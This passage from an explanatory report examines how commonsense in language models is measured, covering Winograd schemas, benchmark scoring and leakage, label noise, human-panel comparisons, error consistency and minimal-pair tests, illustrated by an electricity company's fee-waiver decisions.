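Hector Levesque, who later worked with Brachman on the definition of common sense given above, proposed the Winograd schema challenge with two colleagues in 2012. He wanted questions that a person could answer at once but a program could not answer by counting which words tend to occur together. Each question has a twin that differs by one word. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who published such a pair in 1972.

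*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard example: "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big." People take "it" to mean the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", they take it to mean the suitcase. Grammar allows either reading of both sentences, so the reader has to know that an object fits into a container only if it is smaller than the space inside.

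A program that knows nothing about size but has often seen "suitcase" near words like "big" and "small" would answer "suitcase" both times, getting one version right and the other wrong. A program that always picks the first noun would do no better. To get both right, a program has to switch its answer when the adjective changes, and Levesque expected that word counts would not produce the switch. Some pairs are too easy, and Levesque gave the example "The women stopped taking pills because they were pregnant". Changing the last word to "carcinogenic" changes what "they" refers to, but a program needs to know only that women get pregnant and pills don't.

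Twin sentences test a model fully only if the examiner scores them as pairs. A program that gives the same noun for both twins gets 50 per cent of the sentences right but none of the pairs. A coin toss gets, on average, 50 per cent of the sentences and 25 per cent of the pairs. If a model gets a share *a* of the sentences right, and *a* is at least one half, its share of complete pairs lies between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. So a score of 90 per cent on single sentences guarantees at least 80 per cent of the pairs, but a score of 70 per cent guarantees only 40 per cent.

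For a few years the Winograd Schema Challenge looked very hard. At its only contest, in 2016, the best of four entrants scored 58 per cent in the first round. The organisers cancelled the next contest, planned for 2018, because too few people were likely to enter. In 2018 a group of neural networks reached 63.7 per cent on the full set of schemas. A year later, a language model trained further on similar questions reached 90.1 per cent, and in 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent without such training. People score between 92 and 96 per cent.

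### Larger benchmarks and how they are scored

By then researchers had written larger benchmarks. WinoGrande (2019) contains about 44,000 problems in Levesque's style. CommonsenseQA (2019) draws its questions from a database of everyday facts. In HellaSwag (2019) the model chooses the right ending for a short passage from four candidates, which were filtered to remove wrong endings that a program could easily spot. Social IQa (2019) offers three answers to a question about how people feel or act, and PIQA (2020) offers two ways to do a practical task.

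*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2022) includes a Social IQa question in which Jordan was in charge of the food for a camping trip and left all of it at home. The correct answer is that he felt horrible about letting his friends down. In a PIQA question about making Halloween lanterns, the correct answer is to draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each.

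A model doesn't have to write anything to take such a test. For a question *x* and a candidate answer *y* made of *n* tokens, Li and colleagues compute

*s*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

which is the average log-probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens when they follow the question. The candidate with the highest *s* counts as the model's answer. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long, since every extra token multiplies in another probability below one. The benchmark score is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the key.

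Li and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt and the choice of scoring formula, which have little to do with common sense, could change a model's result by up to 19 per cent. A low score may therefore reflect a poor choice of prompt or formula, and two published scores are comparable only if the testers made the same choices.

### Right answers without the question

Li and colleagues also checked the benchmarks themselves by having Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (numbers set during training), score the candidate answers with the question removed. If the answers contained no clues, Gopher would have done no better than chance. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, with and without the question. The last column is for UNICORN, a much smaller model that was further trained on six common-sense datasets and held the best results at the time.

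| Benchmark | Chance | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, question and answers | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 93.9 |
| PIQA | 50.0 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 90.1 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 83.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 91.3 |

On PIQA, giving Gopher the question along with the answers raised its score by only about seven points. On WinoGrande and Social IQa, the answers alone barely helped, so a score on those two is better evidence that the model used the situation described.

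Larger models were also better at this guessing. On HellaSwag, the smallest version that Li and colleagues tested scored 25.8 per cent from the answers alone, about the same as chance, while Gopher scored 57 per cent. Some of what looks like better common sense in larger models can therefore be a better ability to recognise which answer looks right. The full scores rose faster than the answers-only scores on all four benchmarks, however, so larger models also made more use of the question. Li and colleagues estimated that, at the rate they observed, a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on three of the benchmarks. UNICORN, with 11 billion parameters, already scored far higher than Gopher, so the estimate does not apply to models trained differently.

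Gopher may have used common sense even when it guessed without seeing the question. If one of two PIQA answers is to dry a wet phone in a hot oven, a person would use common sense to reject it without knowing the question. The answers-only result therefore does not prove that the model lacks everyday knowledge, but it does show that a model can earn much of its score without applying that knowledge to the case it has been given. The electricity company needs a model that applies it to each case. The company could run the same check on its archive. If its clerks refused 80 per cent of past requests, a model that refused every request without reading the letters would agree with them 80 per cent of the time.

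### Questions the model may have read before

Some benchmarks consist of text from the web, which developers also use to train language models. HellaSwag's passages come from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of practical instructions. PIQA's tasks come from a similar site, Instructables. A model trained on the original WikiHow article may recognise the true ending of a HellaSwag passage without working out what would happen next. A published benchmark's questions and answers can also end up in the training text of later models.

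To try to prevent this, Gopher's developers removed documents that overlapped substantially with the test sets, so plain copying probably does not explain most of the results in the table. Such a filter works less well against paraphrases, translations and discussions of a famous question.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, raise this concern about the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to say where Sally will look for an object that somebody moved while she was away. Children meet situations like this in ordinary life, but a model may have read the test and its expected answer. They base their argument on how widely such questions have circulated and do not measure how much prior exposure raises a model's score. A tester could measure this by comparing the model's score on the published questions with its score on new questions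 of the same difficulty. The company can draw new questions from its customers' letters, which have never been on the web.

### Labels that most people reject

Someone has to decide which answers are correct. Nguyen and colleagues, citing an audit by Ying and colleagues, report that new labels collected for common-sense benchmarks contradicted up to a quarter of the old ones. Ying and colleagues drew 30 questions at random from each of ten tests and recruited 240 people online to answer them. Each person answered the 30 questions from one test, rating every answer option on a slider from 1 to 100 instead of picking one.

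On average, 63.5 per cent of participants agreed with the official label. On 80 of the 300 questions (26.67 per cent), fewer than half did. One question asked whether the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. Most participants thought it was, but the official label is "unsupportive".

Some of those 80 questions had more than two options, so the official answer can fall short of half and still be the most popular one, in which case "contradicted" is too strong a word. If all 80 had only two options, a model that always sided with the majority would score 73 per cent. A model with a perfect score would disagree with most people on 80 questions, and would have learned the opinions of whoever wrote the key.

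The figure of a quarter also applies only to the ten tests audited. Eight of them came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and included irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and whether a remark is supportive, all of which people can reasonably disagree about. PIQA and WinoGrande were not in the audit, and there is no reason to assume that a quarter of their labels are wrong too. Some questions about fee waivers have undisputed answers, such as whether the dead can sign, but clerks may well disagree about whether a customer's illness was serious enough to excuse a late payment.

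A key with one right answer per question also doesn't record how firmly people hold that answer. In the audit, 57.69 per cent of the slider ratings fell between 20 and 80, although nearly all the official labels correspond to one end of the scale or the other. In a revised version of the paper, which covers nine benchmarks, Ying and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were. Many were confident in their middling ratings, so participants who gave a rating of 60 often held a definite view that something was partly true.

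Labels vary even when the questions are simpler. Kejriwal and colleagues asked online workers whether sentences such as "He drinks milk" were plausible, using two thousand sentences from a benchmark called ComVE. They had a smaller group label a different benchmark under laboratory conditions. One of the things they measured was *level noise*, the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels:

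LN = SD(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ),

where *m*ᵢ is the share of sentences that annotator *i* accepted. It is zero if all annotators accept the same share, and rises if some are more lenient than others. Kejriwal and colleagues found noise of several kinds in both settings. It shifted their estimates of human performance by almost 10 per cent in some cases, and their estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 per cent.

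The human baseline on Social IQa is 90 per cent or lower, measured against a key that other people wrote. Kejriwal and colleagues doubt that the participants were simply wrong on the remaining questions. If that doubt is justified, a model that scores 95 per cent may agree more closely with the people who wrote the key without having better social sense than the participants.

### EWoK's crossed pairs

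Anna Ivanova and colleagues released EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) in 2024 and designed it to reduce clues to the answer in the wording. It has 4,374 items in 11 domains, from social interactions to spatial relations. Each item combines two contexts with two statements, and each statement is plausible in only one of the contexts.

Suppose, for instance, that a piano stands in front of Ali. In context *C*₁ he turns left, and in context *C*₂ he turns right. Statement *T*₁ places the piano on his right, and *T*₂ places it on his left. A model that keeps track of the scene should satisfy both

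P(*T*₁ | *C*₁) > P(*T*₁ | *C*₂) and P(*T*₂ | *C*₂) > P(*T*₂ | *C*₁).

Each comparison has the same statement on both sides, so the statement's own likelihood doesn't affect the result. A model that ignores the context gives both sides the same probability and does no better than chance, whereas Gopher scored 23 points above chance on PIQA while ignoring the context. Matching words doesn't help in this example either, because the piano ends up on Ali's right when he turns left.

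Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and collected judgements from people on the same material. Every model did worse than people overall, and the results varied widely between domains. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and newer models have since overtaken all 20, so the scores are out of date. The design is still useful, and the company could adapt it by pairing each of two letters with each of two replies. It does not solve the problem of disputed labels, because somebody still has to decide which statement fits which context.

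### SimpleBench in 2026

As models neared top scores on older benchmarks, a small team built SimpleBench from questions that people find easy and models found hard. The questions cover space and time, social situations, and deliberately misleading wording. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the procedure in *SimpleBench*. The test has 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17 per cent. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average accuracy.

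The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7 per cent. According to an early version of the SimpleBench site, people outperformed all 13 models tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 41.7 per cent. By about November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the models with 76.4 per cent. In a June 2026 newsletter, Doroshenko reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 81.9 per cent, against 79.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. According to the introduction on the SimpleBench site, which gives the same score for Claude Fable, people still outperform every model.

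Scores on the leaderboard seem to have risen since. *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September by the browser company Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5, both above the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra is level with the baseline at 83.6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is slightly below it at 82.4. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified because it could not recheck the original, so they are weaker evidence than the team's own results.

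Even if the copy is accurate, it doesn't establish that the best models now beat people. The baseline comes from nine people who, according to Tabbit, each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way. The true margin is wider, because one careless participant would affect 25 answers. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points and the older Claude Fable 5's deficit of 1.8 are both well within it. The models of 2024 scored more than 40 points below people on SimpleBench, but the benchmark can no longer show whether people or the best models are ahead.

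Human baselines can also be systematically wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models are worse than people at understanding very simple statements. It concludes that the earlier comparison overestimated people and underestimated the models, and that people and the weaker models had trouble with the same kind of question. A company comparing a model with its clerks therefore has to test the clerks as carefully as the model.

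Instructions also affect a model's answers. The standard SimpleBench prompt tells the model that it is an expert at reasoning and always picks "the most realistic answer", which is good advice for a trick question. The electricity company's prompt would more likely tell the model to apply the signature rule.

### What a high score rules out

A model that did not know that the dead stay dead, or that small things fit into large ones, could do well on WinoGrande or EWoK only if it had already seen the items. High scores on several such benchmarks are therefore good evidence that a model is not grossly ignorant of everyday life. The company can reasonably use these scores to exclude a model that does far worse than the other models, provided someone has checked that the test format didn't cause the low scores. It should not choose between two models on a difference of three or four points, because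 a different group of annotators might have reversed the order.

The company can learn much less from a high score about what a fee decision would depend on. A benchmark question states the relevant facts in a few lines and includes the right answer among the options. The daughter's letter may mention her father's death in the middle of a complaint about the bank, with no indication that the death matters to the signature.

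These benchmarks also seldom include an instruction that conflicts with common sense. When a model chooses the sensible way to make a lantern, it isn't going against any rule. The fee model's instructions, however, require the account holder to sign in person. To find out whether the model lets the father's death override that rule, the company has to give it the rule and the letter together.

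## Comparisons with the judgments of many people

No published answer key covers the combination of the company's rule and a customer's letter. The company could treat its clerks' answer as the correct one, but clerks disagree, as people in general do, even about matters that each of them finds obvious. When researchers asked 21 people whether "eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed and 9 did not. It would be odd to mark a model wrong for giving the same answer as those 9.

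Researchers can ask the model and many people the same questions, then see where the model's answers fall among the people's. This way, they don't have to choose one right answer. The results depend on which people they ask and what they count as agreement.

### A survey for people and models

Nguyen and colleagues used 4,407 short statements, including the one about success. Some are as plain as "A ball is round". Others come from news stories, political campaign emails and books of aphorisms. In September 2022, 2,046 people recruited online each rated 50 randomly chosen statements, so each statement received about 23 ratings. They said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most people would. Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions, in separate sessions so that one answer could not influence the other.

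The researchers calculated how often each participant matched the human majority (the consensus score, *C*) and how often each correctly predicted it (the awareness score, *A*). *Commonsensicality*, *M*, is the geometric mean of the two:

*M* = √(*C* × *A*).

A model that agrees with the majority on 80 per cent of the statements and correctly predicts the majority's view on 85 per cent scores √(0.80 × 0.85), or about 0.82. People are scored in the same way, and nobody has to decide which statements are true.

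The median person scored 79.4 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues compared a model with a person by recalculating the model's score on the 50 statements that person had rated. On this comparison, 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of the people. The table gives scores for seven of the models, in per cent. Its last column is a rating from LMArena, a website where users see two models' answers and choose the one they prefer.

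| Model | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality | LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 1,232 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 1,324 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 1,155 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 | 1,461 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 1,322 |
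| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 1,441 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | July 2023 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 1,147 |

Users preferred GPT-5 to every other model in the table, but it scored lower on commonsensicality than the small and much older Mistral-7B. Across the 24 models with an LMArena rating, the correlation between rating and commonsensicality was 0.22, which could easily be chance. High benchmark scores did not predict commonsensicality either. GPT-4o got 96.6 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of everyday science questions with an answer key, and Mistral-7B got 77.6 per cent. Within most families, larger models did score higher, and a model ten times larger scored about 8.6 points higher on average.

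Thirty-four of the 35 models came out between October 2022 and June 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The other, GPT-5, normally reasons before it answers, but the researchers told it to leave out any explanation or reasoning. The results are therefore poor evidence about a current model that has time to reason through a letter.

The choice of statements also limits the conclusion. About three in ten are aphorisms or lines from campaign emails, such as "We should support abortion and woman's right to choose". A model that declines to take a political side scores lower, although declining doesn't show a lack of common sense. Almost all the models scored significantly higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only statements of fact or statements about the physical world. The fee model depends mostly on facts of that kind, such as the fact that dead people cannot sign.

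GPT-5 scored nearly eight points higher on predicting the majority's view than on sharing it. A company that wants ordinary judgement might therefore do better to ask a model what most people would consider fair than what the model itself considers fair. The company would have to test this, since the survey did not include any decisions.

### Whether models know what people disagree about

Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether a model can reproduce the disagreement among people. They treated a model that outputs "yes" with a probability of 0.9 as an imaginary population in which 90 per cent say yes. A statement's consensus score measures how united this population is. If a share *d* agrees with the statement, the score is 2|*d* − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The statement's awareness score is the share who correctly predict the majority's answer. The researchers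 again combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean.

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected others to agree. This gives the statement a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a commonsensicality of 0.83. In the population simulated with GPT-3.5, 95 per cent agreed with the statement but only 40 per cent expected others to, so its commonsensicality was 0.60.

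Across all statements, the best models' scores correlated with the human scores at up to 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13. When the researchers split the people at random into two halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.60. That figure probably understates how well people could do, because each half had only eleven or twelve ratings per statement, while the models were compared with all 23 ratings. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the imagined population was nearly unanimous where real people were divided.

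### What counts as reasonable

Companies and courts often have to apply standards such as "reasonable notice". Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and models to give a number for 25 such standards, including the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and the minutes a police traffic stop should last. Of the 500 people recruited online, about half gave the amount they thought reasonable and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. The 26 models, all from 2024 and 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Each model answered every question 20 times and was told to give only the number.

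The models' median answer was often close to the people's. For the reasonable length of a traffic stop, the median was 12 minutes among people and 15 among models. On two questions, about construction delays and inappropriate comments from a colleague, the researchers could not detect any difference between people and models.

But the spread of the answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, mostly because the models agreed with one another far more than people did. Nearly every model answer to the landlord question was 24 hours. For the price a city may charge for a demonstration permit, the typical distance from the median was 75 dollars for people and zero for models. Patel and colleagues say the models treated a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule. The models' answers varied more than people's on some questions, such as the one about detaining immigrants before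 removal.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement and that no median was wildly different. Their figures for detention are hard to reconcile with this. The median was 10 days for people and 90 for models, and a randomly drawn model answer had about a 94 per cent chance of exceeding a person's. The models also accepted a longer wait for a criminal trial (12 weeks against 6), longer bans on working for a competitor (12 months against 6) and less spending on car safety (5 per cent of profits against 15). The researchers see a possible bias towards governments and companies, though they had not designed the questions to look for one. The models may instead have repeated figures common in statutes and contracts, a possibility the study did not test.

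The electricity company should take the possible bias seriously. If it lets a model decide how soon after a death a family should have written to the company, the model may rate the company's interests as more reasonable than customers do.

### Decisions on behalf of a phone's owner

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, studied decisions to allow or refuse a phone app's request to use the camera, contacts or location. They collected 14,682 of these decisions from 307 people in Britain and the United States, on 111 different requests, and gave the same requests to six models. Where a request came with screenshots, the models received a transcript of them, so that they had the same information as the people.

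The models agreed with the majority on 75 to 86 per cent of the requests, and GPT-4.1 agreed most often. Like the majority, all six allowed every request essential to what the user was doing. Agreement was lower where the choice was a matter of preference, ranging from 60 per cent for GPT-4o to 87 per cent for Mistral Medium 3.

GPT-4o matched the majority on 80 per cent of the requests but matched only 66 per cent of people's individual decisions. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If 55 per cent of people refuse a request, a model that refuses it agrees with the majority but disagrees with the other 45 per cent. When Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short statement of each person's preferences, agreement with individual decisions rose to an average of 70 per cent, though it was 22 per cent for one user and 100 per cent for another.

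The researchers then showed people some of the personalised model's decisions along with its reasons. In the 611 cases where either the person or the model had allowed a request and the other had refused it, people now agreed with the model 49 per cent of the time and still disagreed 42 per cent of the time. They changed their minds more often when the model had been stricter than they were. So a person's first answer is an unreliable record even of their own judgement. But people saw an argument for the model's choice and none for their original one, and some may have deferred to the model.

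### What a matching average hides

Suppose the company asks a hundred clerks how many weeks a family may reasonably take to write to it after a death. Thirty say 4 weeks, forty say 8 and thirty say 26. A model says 8 every time. Its median matches the clerks', but anyone who saw only its answers would think people agreed on the answer.

The company should not want the model to copy the spread of the clerks' answers. A model that gave each answer as often as the clerks do would allow one daughter 4 weeks and another 26 on the same facts. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to give answers closer to the spread of opinion in American surveys, including on questions it had not seen in training. Such training is useful for simulating a survey, but a customer is entitled to a decision that does not depend on chance.

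The company needs to know when its clerks disagree about a letter, because it can then write a clearer rule or pass such letters to a person. It might be able to detect some of these cases from the model's probabilities. In the phone study, GPT-4o tended to be more confident in a decision when more people had made the same one (a correlation of 0.51). GPT-4.1 showed no such relation, so the company would have to check this for the model it uses.

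An average over many cases can mislead in another way. If the clerks and the model both waive 30 per cent of late fees, they may still be waiving them for different customers. To find out, the company has to compare their decisions letter by letter.

### Error consistency

Two deciders who are usually right will agree most of the time even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Error consistency measures how far they are right and wrong on the same cases beyond that. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for image recognition, sets out the calculation, following earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues. If the deciders' accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then by chance they are both right or both wrong on a share

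*p*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

of the cases. If *p*ₒ is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

It is 0 when the two deciders' errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and 1 when they err on exactly the same cases.

If a clerk and a model are each 90 per cent accurate, then by chance both would be right on 81 per cent of the requests and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree in this sense on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. If they agree on 96 per cent, κ is 0.14/0.18, or 0.78. The table gives the corresponding counts for 1,000 requests, of which each decider gets 100 wrong.

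| Both wrong | Only one wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 10 | 180 | 82% | 0 |
| 20 | 160 | 84% | 0.11 |
| 80 | 40 | 96% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Although agreement in that row is 84 per cent, 80 of the model's 100 mistakes are on letters the clerk handles correctly.

Raw agreement misleads in the same way whenever one answer is rare. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models judged whether a set of answers met certain criteria. For one criterion, nearly every verdict was no, so the models agreed often. But κ, calculated on the verdicts themselves, was low because the models disagreed about which few answers deserved a yes.

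A small trial gives only an imprecise estimate of κ. With 100 test letters and ten errors on each side, one shared error gives a κ of 0 and three shared errors give 0.22. Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be. If the model is 98 per cent accurate and the clerk 90, κ cannot exceed 0.31, even if the clerk gets wrong every letter that the model does. A low κ for a very accurate model may therefore mean only that it makes few mistakes, and the company would learn more by reading those mistakes. Even a κ of 1 would not show that the model and the clerk had reached their decisions in the same way.

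People also differ from one another in the errors they make. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared vision models with ten human observers. Agreement between pairs of observers, measured by κ, ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.49. A company that found a κ of 0.4 between its model and a clerk would need to know the κ between two clerks before concluding that the model's errors are unusual.

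### Shared errors between people and language models

Researchers developed the measure for image recognition, where *LAION-C* reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. There are fewer results for language models, and they do not all agree.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people with AI agents on 500 questions that required searching through collections of documents. Overall accuracy was similar, but agreement (κ) between people and each agent was only 0.06 to 0.24. People failed 86 of the questions, and at least 70 per cent of the models answered 24 of those correctly. The researchers attribute such failures to inattention from fatigue and to missed negations. The models sometimes failed to find the right document.

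*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models made similar mistakes in everyday reasoning, such as working out where one object is relative to another. Changing a single word in a problem could make both more or less accurate. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and wording, gemma-4-12b's answers correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as the participants' answers correlated with one another.

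The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different tasks and measures. Searching through long documents tires people but not models, whereas both can go wrong on the few words of a short problem about a wagon. Deciding a fee request combines the two kinds of task, since the clerk has to find the relevant fact in a long letter and then work out what follows from it. The company cannot infer its own κ from either result.

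### Shared errors between models

If one model's errors differ from the clerks', the company might ask a second model to check the first. This works only to the extent that the two models make different errors. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no decision, they give the same answer, so the company gets no warning. In the table above, a second model with independent errors would miss 10 of the first one's 100 mistakes, and one with a κ of 0.78 would miss 80.

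*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this overlap for 2,485 pairs of models on a large collection of benchmark questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. With three equally tempting wrong options, the figure would be about 33 per cent. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, since the more accurate the two models were, the more often their remaining errors coincided. Choosing a second model from another company would therefore add less independence than one might hope.

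*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found hints of the same thing in GPT-4.1 and several Claude models, using 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each usually gave that answer consistently when asked repeatedly. The sample is small, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, too, different models showed much the same pattern of successes and errors.

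These studies concern exam questions and short problems, and the models in the 2025 study are no longer current. Still, the studies give the company a reason to measure the overlap between two models before it counts their agreement as two opinions. The 26 models that gave 24 hours as reasonable notice for a landlord did not provide 26 independent judgments.

### Whose majority

The commonsensicality survey measured majority opinion only among English-speaking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Nearly all the participants lived in the United States, four in five were white, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. With about 23 ratings per statement, a narrow majority may also be due to chance. If 57 per cent of all such workers agreed with the saying about success, about a quarter of 21-person panels would still have a majority against it.

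Patel and colleagues compared the models' answers across all 25 questions with those of different groups on the panel. The models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and graduates. The differences were small, between 0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations. But nearly three-quarters of the panel was white, so a model that matched the panel's average would mostly be matching white respondents.

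An average can also hide differences between communities. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and models marked answers to riddles from many language communities. Overall, the models' marks agreed with people's about as well as two people's marks agreed with each other (κ of about 0.80 in both cases). But agreement between models and people ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan, so an electricity company with Swahili-speaking customers could not rely on the overall figure.

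How well a model can replace the human panel depends on the task, though results like the overall one make the replacement appealing and it would be cheaper than paying clerks to read letters twice. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people sorted reasoning failures into types and agreed with each other with a κ of 0.66, but neither had a κ above 0.09 with the original model judge. The models that marked riddles nearly as well as people also did worse when they had to identify the type of error in an answer.

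How the people and the model are tested matters as much as which people are chosen. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements*, the re-examination of very simple statements mentioned earlier, found that even the old Llama-2-70B was almost perfectly accurate when the researchers looked at its probabilities instead of its written answers. The company's clerks should read the same letters as the model, with the same rule in front of them, and without knowing what the model decided.

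The company should choose whom to ask based on what it wants to know. Clerks are the right panel for finding out whether the model's errors will occur where the company checks for them. They are a poor choice for judging whether a bereaved family is treated reasonably, because they have learned the company's habits. Customers who have had to settle a relative's accounts would know more about that, and a complaints lawyer would know more about whether a refusal is lawful.

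No choice of panel guarantees that the majority is right. In the phone study, Groschupp and colleagues defined in advance when a request was plainly unnecessary, for example when it had nothing to do with the app's purpose. Six requests met the definition, and the majority allowed two of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, so they agreed with the majority on only 67 per cent of these requests. DeepSeek-V3 refused three and agreed on 50 per cent. Grok 3 also refused three but agreed on 83 per cent, the joint highest score. Ranking the models by agreement therefore places Grok 3 above GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, although they refused every unnecessary request and it allowed half of them.

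A majority can also be unjust. If most clerks favour customers who write the way they do, adding more clerks to the panel will only make the unfair standard look better established.

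## Experiments that change one detail of a case

A model can make the same decisions as a panel of clerks for reasons the clerks would reject. The clerks might waive the daughter's fees because she is her father's executor, while the model waives them because her letter is polite. If most executors write politely, comparing more decisions may never reveal the difference. The company can test for it as Pfungst did with Hans, by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same.

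Two versions of a case that differ in one detail form a *minimal pair*. The decision should stay the same if the detail should not matter, as with the customer's name, and otherwise change in a direction the company has written down beforehand. Winograd's twin sentences apply the same idea to reading.

### Four versions of one letter

Suppose the company waives late fees that built up because a customer could not pay, if someone entitled to act for the account asks. The daughter writes: "My father, the account holder, died in March. His bank froze the account he paid you from, and you added two late fees in April. I enclose his death certificate and the papers naming me as executor." The company should waive the fees. It then tests the model on four other versions of her letter.

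| Change to the letter | Should it matter? | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| The first sentence reads "Dad passed in March" | No | Waive |
| The family's surname is Adeyemi, not Miller | No | Waive |
| The papers name her brother as executor | Yes | Refuse until he signs |
| The company added the fees in January, not April | Yes | Refuse |

With many such letters, the company can calculate two failure rates:

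false-change rate = irrelevant changes that altered the decision / all irrelevant changes tried

missed-change rate = relevant changes that did not alter the decision as they should / all relevant changes tried

The test needs both relevant and irrelevant pairs. A model that refuses every letter has a false-change rate of zero, because nothing alters its decision, but its missed-change rate is 100 per cent. A model that waives fees whenever a letter contains the word "executor" gets the first two versions right and the last two wrong. Deciding by coin toss changes the decision in half of the irrelevant pairs, but goes from "waive" to "refuse" in only a quarter of the relevant ones.

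The company also has to send the model the same letter twice, because software picks a model's words partly by chance and the decision can change even when the letter doesn't. If the model waives a fee with probability 0.9 each time, two identical letters will get different decisions in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent, of trials. If changing the surname also changes the decision in 18 per cent of trials, that is no evidence that the surname matters.

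Changing only one detail is hard because other details can depend on it. Replacing "died" with "retired" would leave a death certificate enclosed with the letter, and the model might refuse because of that contradiction.

### Walk or drive

The best-known question of this kind appeared on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. A user called Kevin wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The distance is irrelevant here because the car has to be at the car wash, although distance does settle most questions about walking or driving.

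Opper, a company that sells access to many models, then put the question to 53 of them, asking each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On a single run, 11 correctly chose "drive". When Opper asked each model ten times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single run, but gave the reason that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but chose "walk".

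Opper also had a survey firm put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". In a sample that large, chance accounts for less than one point either way. Inattention could have a much larger effect, and Wunderlich doesn't say how the firm screened for it. But inattention alone would explain the result only if 57 per cent of respondents pressed a button at random and everyone else chose "drive". That seems high, so some people probably made the same mistake as the models or understood the question differently.

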